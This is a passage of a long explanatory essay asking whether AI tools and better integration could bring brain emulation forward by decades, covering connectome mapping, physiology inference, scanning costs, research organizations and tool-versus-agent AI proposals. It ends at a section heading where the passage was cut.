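# Can scientists integrate many narrow AI tools fast enough to bring brain emulation forward by decades?

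## The tools in a brain-emulation program and the work between them

A brain emulation is a computer model that reproduces a brain's outputs by reproducing its internal causal dynamics at a chosen level of detail. Neuroscientists have built early models of nearly the whole brain of a worm, a larval zebrafish and a fruit fly. They have also modeled parts of the mouse brain and run very large networks meant to represent the human brain, though the wiring of those human networks is mostly guesswork. Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom drew up a roadmap for the field in 2008. Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues reviewed progress since then in *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (2025) and estimated that fewer than 500 people worldwide work directly on brain emulation.

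Those few people depend on a long series of specialized tools, and AI now does much of the work in some of them, above all in tracing neurons through microscope images. Most of these AI systems are narrow tools, which each do one kind of task and rely on people to start them and use their output. Someone also has to connect the tools. If AI makes each tool much faster, connecting them could become the slowest step, and the people who run a program might want to give that work to an AI system as well. Whether that would be necessary depends on what the tools do and what work has to happen between them.

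### Emulation and simulation

Zanichelli and colleagues take their central distinction from Sandberg and Bostrom. A simulation matches a system's outputs by any means that works, while an emulation matches them by implementing the same internal causes. In their example, a language model trained on someone's diary may copy the writer's style and opinions very well, but it will probably give an invented answer when asked about a childhood memory that the diary never mentions. An emulation of the writer's brain would retrieve the memory, or report that there was none.

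This makes an emulation harder to check than a simulation, because a model can produce the right behavior from the wrong wiring.

"At a chosen level of detail" is vague, so the field has had to set minimum standards. On the website for *State of Brain Emulation 2025*, Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues (2025) set five requirements for a "minimal brain emulation". It must cover approximately all the neurons, follow an accurate map of the synapses (the junctions between neurons), include different cell types, treat each neuron as at least a single electrical unit, and run on the timescale at which neurons fire. They define "whole brain" there as at least 95% of the neurons across 95% of the brain's volume; the preprint had required 90% of the neurons. Meeting these requirements does not guarantee accuracy, which they treat as a separate quantity to measure.

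Those five requirements don't include learning. In *A Guide to Brain Emulation Models* (2025), Maximilian Schons sets a higher standard for what he calls a faithful emulation, which must have connections that grow and disappear, neurons modeled in several compartments, interacting chemical signals, and a virtual body. A recent fly model shows the gap between the two standards. According to Nexithon Technologies' *The Fly in the Machine* (2026), the company Eon Systems connected a replica of 139,255 fly neurons to a simulated body in March 2026. The body walks, turns and grooms its antennae, but the model has no rules for changing its synapses, so it cannot form a memory.

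### From a living brain to a tested model

The program begins by recording neural activity in a live animal. For large numbers of neurons, the usual method is calcium imaging, in which researchers engineer neurons to make a protein that glows when the cell is active, then film the brain through a microscope. Software corrects the film for movement, picks out individual cells and converts their brightness into one activity trace per neuron. In many cell types, traces recorded at 1 to 30 frames a second are too slow to show single spikes, the brief electrical pulses with which neurons signal. Electrodes time spikes to the millisecond but reach only hundreds to a few thousand cells. According to Zanichelli and colleagues, the best recordings cover about 80% of a larval zebrafish's brain and half of a worm's neurons. Schons puts the figure for mice at 1 to 2%.

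Experimenters can also switch chosen neurons on or off with light (optogenetics) and watch how others respond. They need to do this because many different parameter settings of a model can fit the same passive recording. Researchers use some recordings to set the model's parameters and hold back others to test it.

Researchers have to kill the animal to map its brain's wiring. They fix the brain chemically, remove it, cut it into sections tens of nanometers thick and photograph each one with an electron microscope. The gray images of a mouse brain would take up roughly an exabyte (a billion gigabytes) at a resolution of 10 nanometers. They show the tissue's shape in great detail but little of its chemistry. In expansion microscopy, researchers swell the tissue in a gel until an ordinary light microscope can resolve the synapses, and they can then mark particular proteins with dyes to show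 some of its chemistry.

Lab automation belongs mainly at the physical end of the program, where robots and automated instruments turn tissue and a protocol into prepared sections, images and recordings. They could remove a lot of idle time. An electron microscope with 91 beams can image up to 3.6 billion voxels (three-dimensional pixels) a second in bursts, but downtime and sample changes bring the long-run rate down to 100 to 200 million, about 3 to 6% of the peak. Schons would go further and put recording, scanning, processing and modeling in one "brain fab", patterned on chip plants and on diagnostic firms that run over 100,000 tests a day. People would still decide which animal to record and what to stain for.

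Alignment software then stacks the images so that each fiber continues from one section to the next. Misalignment is a leading cause of later mistakes. Segmentation software labels which voxels in the aligned volume belong to which neuron, and related programs find the synapses. Segmentation errors either split one neuron into pieces or merge two neurons into one. Even very rare errors matter, because one millimeter of fiber crosses 50,000 sections, each 20 nanometers thick. An error rate of 0.001% per section would produce an average of one mistake every two millimeters, and neurons in large brains can run for centimeters.

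Proofreading means finding and correcting these errors. People do much of it by hand, and it is the most laborious step in mapping a mammal's brain. Newer software automates part of this work. PATHFINDER, from Google Research, assembles fragments into many candidate neurons, and a separate model with a wider field of view then scores how plausible each candidate's shape is for a real neuron.

The result is a connectome, a map of the neurons and the synapses between them. Complete connectomes exist for the worm and the fruit fly. The *Male CNS Connectome*, produced by the Janelia research campus in Virginia and its partners, covers the whole brain and nerve cord of one male fly. The largest dense map from a mouse covers a cubic millimeter of visual cortex.

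A connectome shows which neurons connect to which, but leaves out most of what a neuron does with its input. Physiology inference is meant to fill this gap by estimating how neurons and synapses behave from their structure, their molecules or their recorded activity. It takes in the connectome, any protein labels and any available recordings, and produces numbers such as the strength of each synapse. There is some evidence that structure carries this information. In a 2021 study of mouse cortex that Zanichelli and colleagues single out, the size of a synapse predicted its strength. Schons compares the larger ambition to speech recognition, where software learned to turn sound into text from huge numbers of matched examples. In neuroscience, a matched example is brain tissue that has been both recorded and mapped, and very few exist. Schons calls the approach speculative and unproven.

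The model puts the wiring and the physiology together. One of the simplest versions in wide use, the leaky integrate-and-fire neuron, needs a single equation:

τ · dV/dt = (E − V) + R · I

V is the neuron's voltage, E is its resting voltage, and I is the current arriving from other neurons. R sets how far a given current moves the voltage, and τ sets how slowly the voltage leaks back to rest. When V crosses a threshold, the neuron fires and V resets. The current I is the sum of the recent firing of every neuron that synapses onto this one, each multiplied by a weight, w. The connectome determines which weights are nonzero. Physiology inference supplies their size and sign, along with τ, R and the threshold. More detailed models divide each neuron into compartments and track its ion channels, and by Schons's estimate a single neuron can then easily have 50,000 parameters.

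Running the model produces predicted neural activity and, if the model has a body, movement. Researchers compare the predicted activity with recordings they set aside for testing. The most developed test of this kind is ZAPBench, a benchmark built on one larval zebrafish. A program receives a short stretch of activity and must predict the next 30 seconds for more than 70,000 neurons. Because a real brain does not repeat itself exactly, Sandberg and Bostrom proposed tolerating any deviation smaller than the variation between repeated trials in the animal. A model passes the behavioral test if an observer cannot tell the virtual animal from the real one, and Schons reports that every current model fails. If a model fails either test, researchers should go back for better data, so the sequence is a loop.

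### The work between the tools

Integration means making one tool's output usable by the next, checking it, settling conflicts and choosing the next step. It happens at hand-offs, where work passes from one tool, person or team to another.

Converting outputs often takes more than clerical work. Laboratories process their recordings in different ways, and many datasets have no record of how they were prepared. A shared file format, Neurodata Without Borders, has begun to help, but it will not match a glowing cell in a film of the living brain to a traced neuron in images of the same brain after death. Checking means asking whether an output is good enough for its next use, and proofreading is the largest example. Conflicts arise when two outputs cannot both be right. Choosing the next step means deciding which measurement, correction or new run of a tool would help most, and a program may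 lack the power to make that choice. OpenWorm, a volunteer-style effort to model the worm, relied on data from other scientists, and its former leader, Stephen Larson, has described how the project had no say in what they gathered next.

A single error can involve all four parts. Suppose that in a fly, neuron A carries a taste signal and neuron B drives a motor neuron, M, that has nothing to do with taste. The fibers of A and B run side by side at a spot where a tissue section is missing. The segmentation software follows A into the gap and continues along B on the other side.

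The connectome now contains one neuron with A's inputs and B's outputs, so the model has a false connection from A to M, with a positive weight that should be zero. When the modelers feed in a sugar signal, M fires in the model but not in the recordings from the living fly.

Errors other than faulty segmentation could produce the same mismatch. The calcium recording may have been too slow to show a few spikes in M. Someone may have matched M to the wrong cell when aligning the recording with the tissue images. Physiology inference may have misclassified an inhibitory synapse as excitatory, or set M's threshold too low. The model may also omit a chemical signal that suppresses M in the real fly. Judging which of these is most likely requires knowing how each tool tends to fail, and a specialist in one tool usually doesn't know that about the others.

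Automatic fitting can make things worse. A routine that adjusts weights to reduce the mismatch may shrink the merged neuron's weight onto M until M stops firing. The model then passes the sugar test with the wrong wiring, so it is a decent simulation of the behavior but not a good emulation of the brain. The fault reappears in a later test where B should drive M but doesn't.

Someone must also choose how to find out. Looking again at the images around the missing section takes little effort, but may be inconclusive for the same reason the software went wrong. Stimulating A with light while recording M would provide much stronger evidence. But the scanned fly is dead, so the experiment needs another fly in which researchers can find the same neurons. This is often possible because many neurons recur from one fly to the next, whereas a neuron in mouse cortex generally has no such counterpart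 in another mouse.

When a proofreader finds the error and separates A from B, the connectome changes, and the people who use it have to infer, fit and test again. Such corrections happen constantly. The map of the cubic millimeter of mouse cortex had reached version 1300 when Zanichelli and colleagues described it, and only about 2% of its neurons had been fully proofread.

### What "saving decades" is measured against

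Saying that AI could bring emulation forward by decades requires a baseline date. Schons, who led the 2025 report, gives the most explicit published dates in his October 2025 guide and his Asimov Press essay, *Building Brains on a Computer* (2026).

| Brain | Optimistic date | More conservative date | Cost of the first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insect or larval fish | 3 to 8 years from 2025 | none given | about $100 million |
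| Mouse | mid-2030s | 10 to 20 years later | about $1 billion |
| Human | late 2040s | 20 to 50 years later | tens of billions of dollars |

The optimistic dates assume generous funding for the intermediate steps and no major setbacks. The mouse and human figures also depend on someone first succeeding with a brain of under a million neurons, and Schons acknowledges that the costs could be ten times higher. He expects a generic brain assembled from many individuals and makes no forecast for a copy of a particular person.

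Some of the assumptions are more demanding than they look. Schons thinks recording a whole mouse brain neuron by neuron may be 20 to 50 years away, so a mouse emulation in the mid-2030s would need physiology inference to work soon. His budget for an insect emulation gives no figure for chemical signaling or long-term changes in wiring, because he considers both too uncertain to estimate. He estimates that the first human connectome alone would cost about $100 billion at today's equipment prices, more than his estimate for the whole human emulation, so the dates also depend on prices continuing to fall.

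Schons sees a path to a mouse connectome in about five years, but MIT's McGovern Institute cites researchers who expect it to take another 10 to 15. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition* (2026), an essay on the forum LessWrong, broadly accepts Schons's dates but takes them to describe an emulation whose synapses don't change. On that reading, a human emulation that can learn would come later.

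These dates limit how much time anyone could save. At the end of 2026, the optimistic date for a mouse emulation is less than ten years away, so it can't be brought forward by decades. The optimistic human date is a little over twenty years away, and bringing it forward by two decades would leave hardly any time to scan a brain. Only the conservative human dates, which run from the late 2060s to the late 2090s, are far enough away to realistically be brought forward by decades.

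The baseline also includes some help from AI, since Schons assumes software will take over nearly all proofreading. Only a speed-up beyond that should count as time saved. He doubts this further speed-up will be very large, because he does not expect gains in single steps to multiply across a pipeline with "dozens of sequential dependencies".

### Four positions

Some people think scientists can integrate the tools themselves, and that with better standards, software and organization they can do it fast enough to save decades. Others think integration has little effect on the date, because experiments on living animals and tissue set the pace and the main shortage is good experimental data. *State of Brain Emulation 2025 at a glance* (2025) also identifies such data as the main shortage. A third group expects people to become the bottleneck, so that programs in a hurry hand integration to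 general agents, AI systems that plan and act over many steps across different kinds of task. A fourth thinks software can automate integration without a general agent, by passing work between many bounded AI services under rules that people set.

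## The case that scientists can integrate the tools themselves

Most hand-offs in a brain-emulation program repeat. The segmentation software may pass its output to the synapse detector thousands of times, but engineers only have to work out once what input the detector needs. After that, each hand-off takes a file in the right format, a test of whether the file is good enough, and a script that starts the next tool. People step in when a test fails. If a program also employs enough people to work full-time on connecting the tools, they might keep up with tools far faster than today's.

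The parts of this argument come from people with different aims. Some want to reorganize laboratories, and others want AI that advises people but never acts on its own.

### Formats, tests and scripts

When a tool has fixed inputs and outputs, teams working on adjacent steps have little to discuss. The segmentation team could replace its entire algorithm, and as long as the new one still labels every voxel with the number of a neuron, the synapse detection team could carry on as before.

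Shared data formats extend this to the whole program. Suppose any tool may need the output of any other. If engineers write a separate converter for each pair, then n tools need up to

n(n − 1)/2

converters. Each tool can pair with n − 1 others, and dividing by two avoids counting every pair twice. Ten tools need up to 45 converters. With a shared format, each tool needs only one, which translates between its own format and the shared one, so ten tools need ten. The gap widens as the program grows. An eleventh tool would take up to ten new converters without the shared format and one with it.

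Forty-five converters is the maximum. If the ten tools formed a line, each passing its output only to the next, nine converters would do and a shared format would save nothing. Emulation programs have more links than that. Researchers use recordings of neural activity to match cells to the connectome, to infer physiology and to run the final test of the model, and a failed test can send them back to almost any earlier step. A connected ten-tool program has between 9 and 45 links, and a shared format needs fewer converters if there are more than ten links.

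Checking is harder to make routine than conversion, but proofreading shows that it can be done. According to Schons, a 2023 report from the Wellcome Trust, a British research charity, estimated that imaging a whole mouse brain would cost $200 to $300 million and human proofreading would cost $7 to $21 billion. He credits Google's PATHFINDER software with cutting human proofreading by a factor of about 80. If that held across a whole mouse brain, proofreading would cost roughly $90 to $260 million, about as much as the imaging.

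E11 Bio, a nonprofit in the San Francisco Bay Area, approaches the same problem by changing the tissue. Its method, PRISM, makes each neuron produce its own combination of protein tags, which serves as a barcode. Researchers then image the tissue by expansion microscopy, and AI software uses the barcodes to correct its own tracing. E11 Bio (2024) expected this to cut the cost of mapping a whole brain at least a hundredfold. In the earlier fly example, where the software joined neuron A to neuron B across a missing section, a similar label would probably have exposed the error because the barcode would have changed across the gap. So far the evidence comes from a small volume of mouse hippocampus. *E11 Bio Releases PRISM Technology for Self-Correcting Neuron Tracing* (Payne, Sheridan and colleagues, 2025) describes a pilot study in which the barcodes made the tracing of labeled neurons more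 accurate.

Proofreading suits automation unusually well because there is a definite answer to whether two fragments belong to the same neuron, and Google's team could train its software on thousands of neurons that people had already verified. Physiology inference has far fewer verified answers, so it is much harder to write a test for its output.

Once the formats and tests exist, ordinary software can run the routine hand-offs. A script can wait for a finished file, test it, and then either start the next tool or, if the test fails, alert someone. None of this requires an ability to plan. Groups can also share this software. In May 2025, for example, E11 Bio released Volara, an open-source package for processing three-dimensional microscope data. Large neuroscience collaborations, such as FlyWire, MICrONS and the International Brain Laboratory, already work partly this way.

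### Organizations that employ integrators

Someone still has to write the converters, maintain the tests and deal with the problems the scripts flag, and universities don't reward this work well. The Federation of American Scientists, a policy organization in Washington, points out that academic incentives work against larger interdisciplinary teams and projects that may not produce publishable results. It promotes an alternative called the focused research organization (FRO), a nonprofit that runs like a start-up and builds a tool or dataset that other scientists need.

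The idea came partly from the difficulties that Adam Marblestone, Sam Rodriques and their colleagues had in starting large brain-mapping projects, according to an article from MIT. Marblestone had worked more or less full time on integration as "director of scientific architecting" at the MIT Media Lab, where he tried to combine individual research efforts into larger ones.

In 2021 Marblestone and Anastasia Gamick founded Convergent Research, which sets up FROs and has launched almost a dozen. Their *Field Notes on Moving Focused Research Organizations Forward* describes a standard FRO as having 10 to 30 full-time staff, a budget of $20 to $50 million and a lifespan of three to seven years. E11 Bio is one of these organizations, and PRISM shows the appeal of this arrangement. The barcodes, the expansion gel and the tracing software depend on one another, since the software can only use labels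 that survive the chemistry and that the microscope can tell apart. A single team can adjust all three together, while separate labs would have to negotiate the changes.

Over four years of running FROs, their founders also learned that some of the work is hard to make routine. At first they copied the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), a US military research funder that writes specific numerical goals into its contracts. Marblestone and Gamick found that nobody could forecast the right goals years in advance. Their teams now keep a fixed long-term aim and revise their near-term goals several times a year. Organizations that develop both software and laboratory hardware have even more to coordinate, and Convergent acts as a kind of "mission control" for them. Some founders struggled to make big decisions quickly, a skill that graduate schools rarely teach, so Convergent now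 recommends executive coaches and managers with industry experience.

This is decent evidence that full-time staff can choose the next step in a complicated project and revise that choice often, but it gives no reason to think they would choose much faster with faster tools.

An emulation program would also be too large for a single FRO. Schons's budget of about $100 million for an insect emulation is twice the top of the FRO range, and his budget for a mouse is ten times larger. Several FROs could divide the work, but that would bring back the hand-offs between organizations. His proposed "brain fab" would avoid them by putting everything in one institution. *Mapping the Brain for Alignment* (Marblestone and Payne, 2025) makes a more modest proposal for the mapping step alone. A lean organization would run a shared imaging facility and map the brains of five small mammals.

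Public money for such organizations is growing. FAS's *NSF Plans to Supercharge FRO-style Independent Labs* describes a US National Science Foundation (NSF) plan to spend up to $1 billion on independent research organizations. In 2026 NSF invited teams to propose projects for its X-Labs initiative, on topics including AI for physical systems.

### AI that advises and people who decide

People who integrate the tools could still use AI for the thinking. Holden Karnofsky (2012), then co-executive director of the charity evaluator GiveWell, distinguished "tool" AI from "agent" AI, and later writers on this question have kept using those terms. Both calculate which action would best achieve some goal, given the data they have. A tool displays the answer, with its likely consequences and the alternatives, whereas an agent carries out the action. Karnofsky's example of a tool was Google Maps, which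 scores possible routes and shows the best one but leaves the driving to the user.

In an emulation program, such a tool might rank the possible causes of a failed test and recommend a measurement. Karnofsky considered the objection that an AI must act to collect data. He answered that a tool can take its existing data as fixed and explain what further data it would need and why. People would review these proposals at first, then drop particular review steps once experience showed that the proposals worked. This would let a program speed up gradually, one kind of decision at a time. It would also blur the distinction between tools and agents, because an AI whose proposals go straight to the laboratory robots is an agent for that kind of decision.

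Karnofsky's argument doesn't require the AI to be narrow. He thought that even an AI with general intelligence could run as a tool, and that people should expect this by default. Gwern replied in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* that agents would be more capable and more valuable. Karnofsky's default has been a poor forecast of what companies would build. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) describes the leading AI companies as increasingly focused on general agents. But a research program can still choose to use an AI as a tool.

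Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher who also studies the brain, supports only half of the case for human integration. He thinks that mapping a brain raises narrow technical questions about microscopes, sample preparation and image processing, which people can evaluate and solve one by one. Turning the map into a working model seems much harder to him, because people would have to spend many hours fitting together observations of the brain, ideas about what each part is for, and an account of the algorithm that might achieve this. If he is right, modelers can't treat physiology inference and simulation as separate tools with fixed inputs and outputs, since they first have to understand what they are modeling.

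Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist who helped develop modern neural networks, has proposed an AI for that more theoretical work. His "Scientist AI" would generate theories that explain the data and estimate how likely each one is, without pursuing goals of its own. Bengio and colleagues describe a research cycle in which the AI considers several competing theories and proposes experiments that would help distinguish between them. People then run the experiments and add the results to the data. Since most research stays within one domain, they think AI systems specialized in that domain might be enough for now. More general versions could help train the specialized ones.

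### What the advocates claim about speed

The boldest figures are for the mouse connectome. The Wellcome Trust's report estimated that it would take up to 17 years. According to Asimov Press' *Barcoding Brains*, E11 Bio expects to deliver one with its partners in five years for $100 million. Marblestone and Payne likewise describe the price of a connectome for an animal like a mouse falling from billions of dollars to tens of millions.

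If E11 Bio is right, this saves about 12 years on one step. Most of the saving comes from better chemistry and software, achieved partly through closer integration. The baseline already includes much of that saving, since Schons cites E11 Bio's barcodes among his reasons for optimism.

The other advocates claim less, or are vaguer. Karnofsky defended tools as safe and useful, which is different from claiming that they make research faster. Byrnes thinks that a radical advance in connectomics could allow emulation to arrive a year or two before other kinds of human-level AI, given enough effort and luck. That lead doesn't measure how much sooner emulation itself would arrive. He also tentatively hoped for whole primate connectomes in the 2020s and human ones in the 2030s. A software engineer from the Princeton group that mapped the fly brain replied that even a mouse connectome within about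 a decade was somewhat optimistic. Bengio and colleagues write that Scientist AI could "dramatically accelerate scientific progress", which is hard to convert into years.

The claim that scientists could save decades by integrating the tools themselves goes well beyond what these advocates say. It requires large savings at many successive steps, including recording and modeling, for which the advocates give no figures.

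### When two outputs conflict

The weakest premise is that formats and tests can make most of the judgment routine. A shared format cuts the number of converters for ten tools from as many as 45 to ten, but it still leaves 45 pairs of outputs that might contradict each other. In the fly example, even if every file were in the right format and every tool passed its own tests, motor neuron M would still fire in the model and stay silent in the fly. The format would help people notice the conflict sooner, but they would still have to work out whether the error was in the segmentation, the recording or the model.

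*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) gives the most developed reply to this. It proposes training data that distinguishes facts from claims. Most sources would be recorded as claims someone made, with the author and date. The AI would treat the truth of each claim as unknown and estimate its probability from all the evidence.

Neuroscientists could do something similar with their tools. The database would record that a certain version of the segmentation software joined A to B across a missing section, rather than that A continues into B. A separate entry would record that M stayed silent in a calcium film taken at a certain frame rate. These entries don't contradict each other, so both can stay, and the AI can use them to estimate the probability that A and B are the same neuron.

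The choice of the next experiment can also become a calculation. In their 2025 paper, Bengio and colleagues would favor experiments with a high expected information gain, meaning the uncertainty about the theories beforehand minus the average uncertainty that would remain afterward. Suppose that only two explanations for M's behavior are left and that they are equally likely. Either the software merged A with B, or the connection is real and the recording missed M's spikes. If an experiment points to the right explanation with probability p, whichever one that is, its expected gain in bits is

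1 + p · log₂ p + (1 − p) · log₂(1 − p)

A second look at the images around the missing section might be right only 60% of the time, for a gain of 0.03 bits. Stimulating A in another fly while recording M with an electrode might be right 95% of the time, for a gain of 0.71 bits, or about 25 times as much information. But the experiment might take weeks, while the second look takes minutes, so the team still has to decide how much the information is worth.

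The calculation also depends on the list including the right explanation. Suppose the connection is real, the recording was fine, and a chemical signal missing from the model keeps M quiet in the living fly. Stimulating A would then probably leave M silent, and the team would wrongly conclude that the software had merged two neurons. A Scientist AI is supposed to come up with such explanations itself, but it is still a research proposal. The 2026 paper specifies what the step that separates facts from claims must achieve but gives no algorithm for it. The paper's safety argument also doesn't cover honest mistakes caused by too little data, which neuroscientists constantly have to worry about.

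Defenders of human integration can also argue, without relying on new AI, that although people will have to settle the hard conflicts, each one they settle makes the next easier. Once the team has traced M's false activity to a missing section, it can write a test that flags every neuron whose path crosses such a gap and whose inputs and outputs look mismatched. Over time, the tests would handle the common conflicts, and staff would only have to settle the unusual ones.

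This is the best argument for the position, and proofreading supports it, since people had to correct thousands of neurons by hand before software could learn from their corrections. The argument is weaker where conflicts don't repeat. Schons notes that each new species often needs its own breakthroughs in method, and the zebrafish dataset that combines activity with wiring took hundreds of rounds of trial and error. Researchers moving from flies to mice and then to humans would have to relearn part of the work each time.

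The staff would also be hard to find. Integrators need to know how tools fail, and much of that knowledge is tacit. Schons says people in this field build up such knowledge over years or decades of hands-on training. That is a reason to keep experienced people in charge of the hard conflicts, but it also means a program can't quickly hire more of them when its tools speed up.

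## The case that data and physical experiments set the pace

A shortage of skilled integrators matters less if the program is usually waiting for data. After more than a year of interviewing experts and reviewing the literature, Zanichelli and colleagues concluded that the main barrier to better brain models is a lack of good experimental data, rather than hardware or algorithms. They estimate that the capacity to collect such data has grown about fivefold per decade since the 1980s. Still, nobody has recorded the full brain of any animal at single-cell resolution.

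On this view, integration takes effort but rarely delays the whole program. Better formats and more staff would get a recording to the modelers sooner, but experimenters would still have to make it first.

### What researchers haven't measured

The worm *C. elegans* has about 300 neurons, and researchers have mapped the wiring of about ten individuals. They know much less about how the neurons behave. For one large dataset that Zanichelli and colleagues describe, a team imaged about 150 head neurons in each of about 60 freely moving worms, 1.7 times a second for 16 minutes. For BAAIWorm, an advanced worm model from 2024, researchers checked only five of the simulated neurons against direct electrical recordings. No worm model includes neuropeptides, small signaling molecules that can affect neurons without passing through a synapse.

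For one kind of worm model, there is a rough estimate of how much data is missing. In 2024 Simeon and colleagues trained neural networks on recordings from 284 worms and could predict activity about 20 time steps ahead, or roughly 14 seconds. In the type of network that improved most with more data, the error fell by a factor of 1.57 each time the data doubled. If the range of the predictions grows as the error shrinks, then reaching 180 steps, nine times as far, takes

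log 9 / log 1.57 ≈ 4.9 doublings

That is about 30 times the data, or roughly 8,400 worms. Simeon and colleagues had already done much of the integration by converting recordings from several sources to a common format, but they still needed recordings from more worms.

In larval zebrafish, recording the brain's activity is further along than mapping its wiring. The ZAPBench recording covers most of one fish's brain for two hours at about one image a second, which is roughly a hundred times too slow to follow the fastest neurons. Researchers have imaged whole larval brains in enough detail to see synapses, but they were still proofreading the results in 2025. They have no substantial data on how the fish's synapses change. They also cannot stimulate all 100,000 neurons one by one, because the larval stage is too short.

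Flies have excellent wiring maps, but their brain activity is hard to record because the air-filled tubes they breathe through run through the brain and scatter light. One method films most of the brain at about 100 images a second, but too coarsely to identify single cells. Another covers the whole brain at 28 images a second, but its depth resolution is about 10 micrometers, while a typical cell body is 2 to 6 micrometers across. Zanichelli and colleagues still list recording and then mapping the same fly's brain as a future project.

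According to the headline of a Chinese news story, 新智元's *果蝇版黑客帝国来了* (2026), Google took ten years to map the fly's brain, and a master's student using OpenAI's GPT-6 took two days to get it flying in the video game Minecraft. That contrast fits the data view, but imaging doesn't necessarily take up most of such a decade. A team had imaged the whole brain of an adult female fly by 2018, and the full connectome followed only in 2024, after about 33 person-years of proofreading.

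Scientists lack both kinds of data for the mouse. The largest dense wiring map covers one of the mouse brain's roughly 500 cubic millimeters. Microscopes can record about a million neurons near the surface of the cortex twice a second, but a mouse has some 70 million neurons, and scattered light hides everything deeper than 1 to 1.5 millimeters. Zanichelli and colleagues foresee no technology that could record them all at a useful speed, so a mouse emulation would depend on physiology inference, which means inferring what neurons do from their structure. The Allen Institute, a research nonprofit in Seattle, expects that scientists would have to do this for some human neurons too, even with far more computing power.

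More money could relieve some of this shortage. At 16 minutes each, 8,400 worms would take 2,240 hours to record. One microscope running eight hours a day could do that in 280 days, and ten could do it in about a month, not counting the time to prepare the worms. More equipment could also speed up work on humans. According to The Transmitter's *Stanford initiative aims to build digital twin of human* (2026), Stanford University plans to train an AI model on about 14,000 hours of brain imaging from roughly 100 people, collected over five years. The imaging can't pick out single neurons, so the model won't be an emulation. Data collection sets the project's schedule, but 14,000 hours over five years is less than eight hours a day, so more scanners and volunteers could presumably shorten it. However, buying more microscopes wouldn't solve the problem that a mouse's brain is opaque.

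### Scanning a human brain

The LessWrong memo *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition* tries to work out which delays would remain if money and intelligence were plentiful. Its author measures scanning in microscope-years (one microscope running for one year).

At a resolution of 10 nanometers, a cubic millimeter contains 10¹⁵ voxels, so a mouse brain contains about 5 × 10¹⁷. An electron microscope that captures 200 million voxels a second would need about 80 years to scan one, and a human brain is 2,400 times larger. Nobody has scanned a whole mouse brain this way, though the memo says 20 microscopes have already done it in four years. The memo's figure also assumes a speed at the top of the usual long-run range, and at the bottom of that range the scan would take twice as long. Zanichelli and colleagues expect a mouse brain to occupy 40 to 50 microscopes for five years,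 which is two to three times as much microscope time as the memo gives.

For expansion microscopy, the memo starts from LICONN, a method that imaged a thousandth of a cubic millimeter in 6.5 hours. A different microscope captures voxels 56 times faster, but at a resolution too coarse to trace every neuron. The memo's best case combines LICONN's tissue preparation with optics as fast as that microscope's, which nobody has done yet.

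| Method | Mouse brain (microscope-years) | Human brain (microscope-years) |
|---|---|---|
| Electron microscopy, memo's rate | 80 | 190,000 |
| Electron microscopy, Zanichelli and colleagues' rate | 200 to 250 | 480,000 to 600,000 |
| Expansion microscopy, speed shown so far | 370 | 900,000 |
| Expansion microscopy with much faster optics | 7 | 16,000 |

These totals are huge, but a program can divide them among as many microscopes as it can afford. In the best case, 16,000 microscopes would scan a human brain in a year. According to the memo, their components would cost $1 to $2 billion, and processing the tissue would require a staff of 1,000 to 2,000.

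Extra microscopes don't speed up the chemical preparation of brain tissue. In the memo's plan, technicians cut the brain into 1.2 million blocks of one cubic millimeter. Each block needs about 12 hours for the first gel to set, 4 hours of chemical treatment to loosen the proteins, 2 hours to swell, 12 hours for a second gel and expansion, and 4 hours for each round of staining. The author concludes that the chemistry takes at least several weeks, however much money the program has.

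The listed steps take only 34 hours per block, and many blocks can go through them at once. The list starts after the brain has been fixed, so fixation may explain some of the gap. The memo also allows 6.5 hours to image each block, but LICONN took that long to image a thousandth of one. Even with the faster optics, a full block would take nearly five days. But corrections of a few weeks hardly affect the date of human emulation on a scale of decades.

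### Mouse brains and changing synapses

Scanning destroys the brain, so a team that misses something can't go back for it. The team might leave out a protein that turns out to matter, use too coarse a resolution in one region, or distort the tissue while swelling it. The memo's author would therefore scan at least one whole mouse brain, and plausibly many, before any human one. Even if each round of building, testing and fixing takes an optimistic two months, this adds several months.

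Two months is optimistic, partly because scanning a mouse brain in that time would require about 2,200 microscopes of the kind LICONN used, or about 40 of a faster kind that nobody has built.

The biggest unknown in the memo is how synapses change. The equations for how a neuron responds to its input over milliseconds are well established. Over minutes and hours, synapses strengthen or weaken, and over days and weeks, the brain forms new ones and removes old ones. Researchers know much less about the rules for these slower changes, which are hard to measure. Mapping all of an animal's synapses kills it, so nobody can track how they all change as it learns, even for a few hours.

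The memo's alternative is to grow neurons in dishes, stimulate them, fix them at a chosen moment and measure the molecules inside, which gives one snapshot per neuron. A million snapshots would cost about $100 million and a hundred million would cost $5 to $10 billion, but nobody knows how many are needed. According to the memo, nobody has tried to learn the full rules for even one type of neuron. Neurons in a dish may also change differently from those in a brain. Simulating the molecules instead would currently cost 1,000 to 10,000 times as much per measurement, though each simulation would provide more information.

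Whether these rules delay emulation depends on whether the emulation has to learn. A minimal brain emulation doesn't, so it could do without them. One that learns would need them, and they would probably have to be quite accurate. According to the memo, common drugs can impair memory or alter emotion by changing the brain's chemistry, and slightly wrong rules would probably have similar effects on an emulated person.

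### How long it would take with superintelligent AI

The author then supposes that superintelligent AI arrives tomorrow and removes every delay that isn't physical. Human emulation would still take about a year or more. Learning how neurons respond and change would take 3 to 12 months, mainly because each batch of neurons needs 1 to 3 months to mature. Validation on mice would take 2 to 4 months, and the human scan another 2 to 4.

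If the steps run one after another, they take 7 to 20 months in total. The memo's very optimistic figure of about 6 months works only if the steps overlap a little. That seems possible, since a team could start scanning a mouse brain before it had finished learning the rules.

The equipment is a bigger problem. Fitting 16,000 microscope-years into 2 to 4 months takes 48,000 to 96,000 microscopes, and the memo estimates that the world makes a few hundred comparable research instruments a year. At $50,000 to $100,000 each, the components would cost $2.4 to $9.6 billion, roughly in line with the $10 billion the memo assumes for equipment. But the schedule includes no time to build them. Factories could start during the earlier steps, though only if someone placed the orders before the mouse tests had shown what the microscopes needed to record. Two or three years seems more realistic than one.

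Even three years is short, which counts against the view that physical work sets the pace. The same author thinks human emulation is decades away without such AI. If the physical steps take only a few years, most of those decades must go to other things, such as inventing methods, raising money, training people and deciding what to measure. Integration wouldn't explain the whole difference, because a superintelligent AI with $10 billion would do much more than connect existing tools.

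### Whether integration can save physical time

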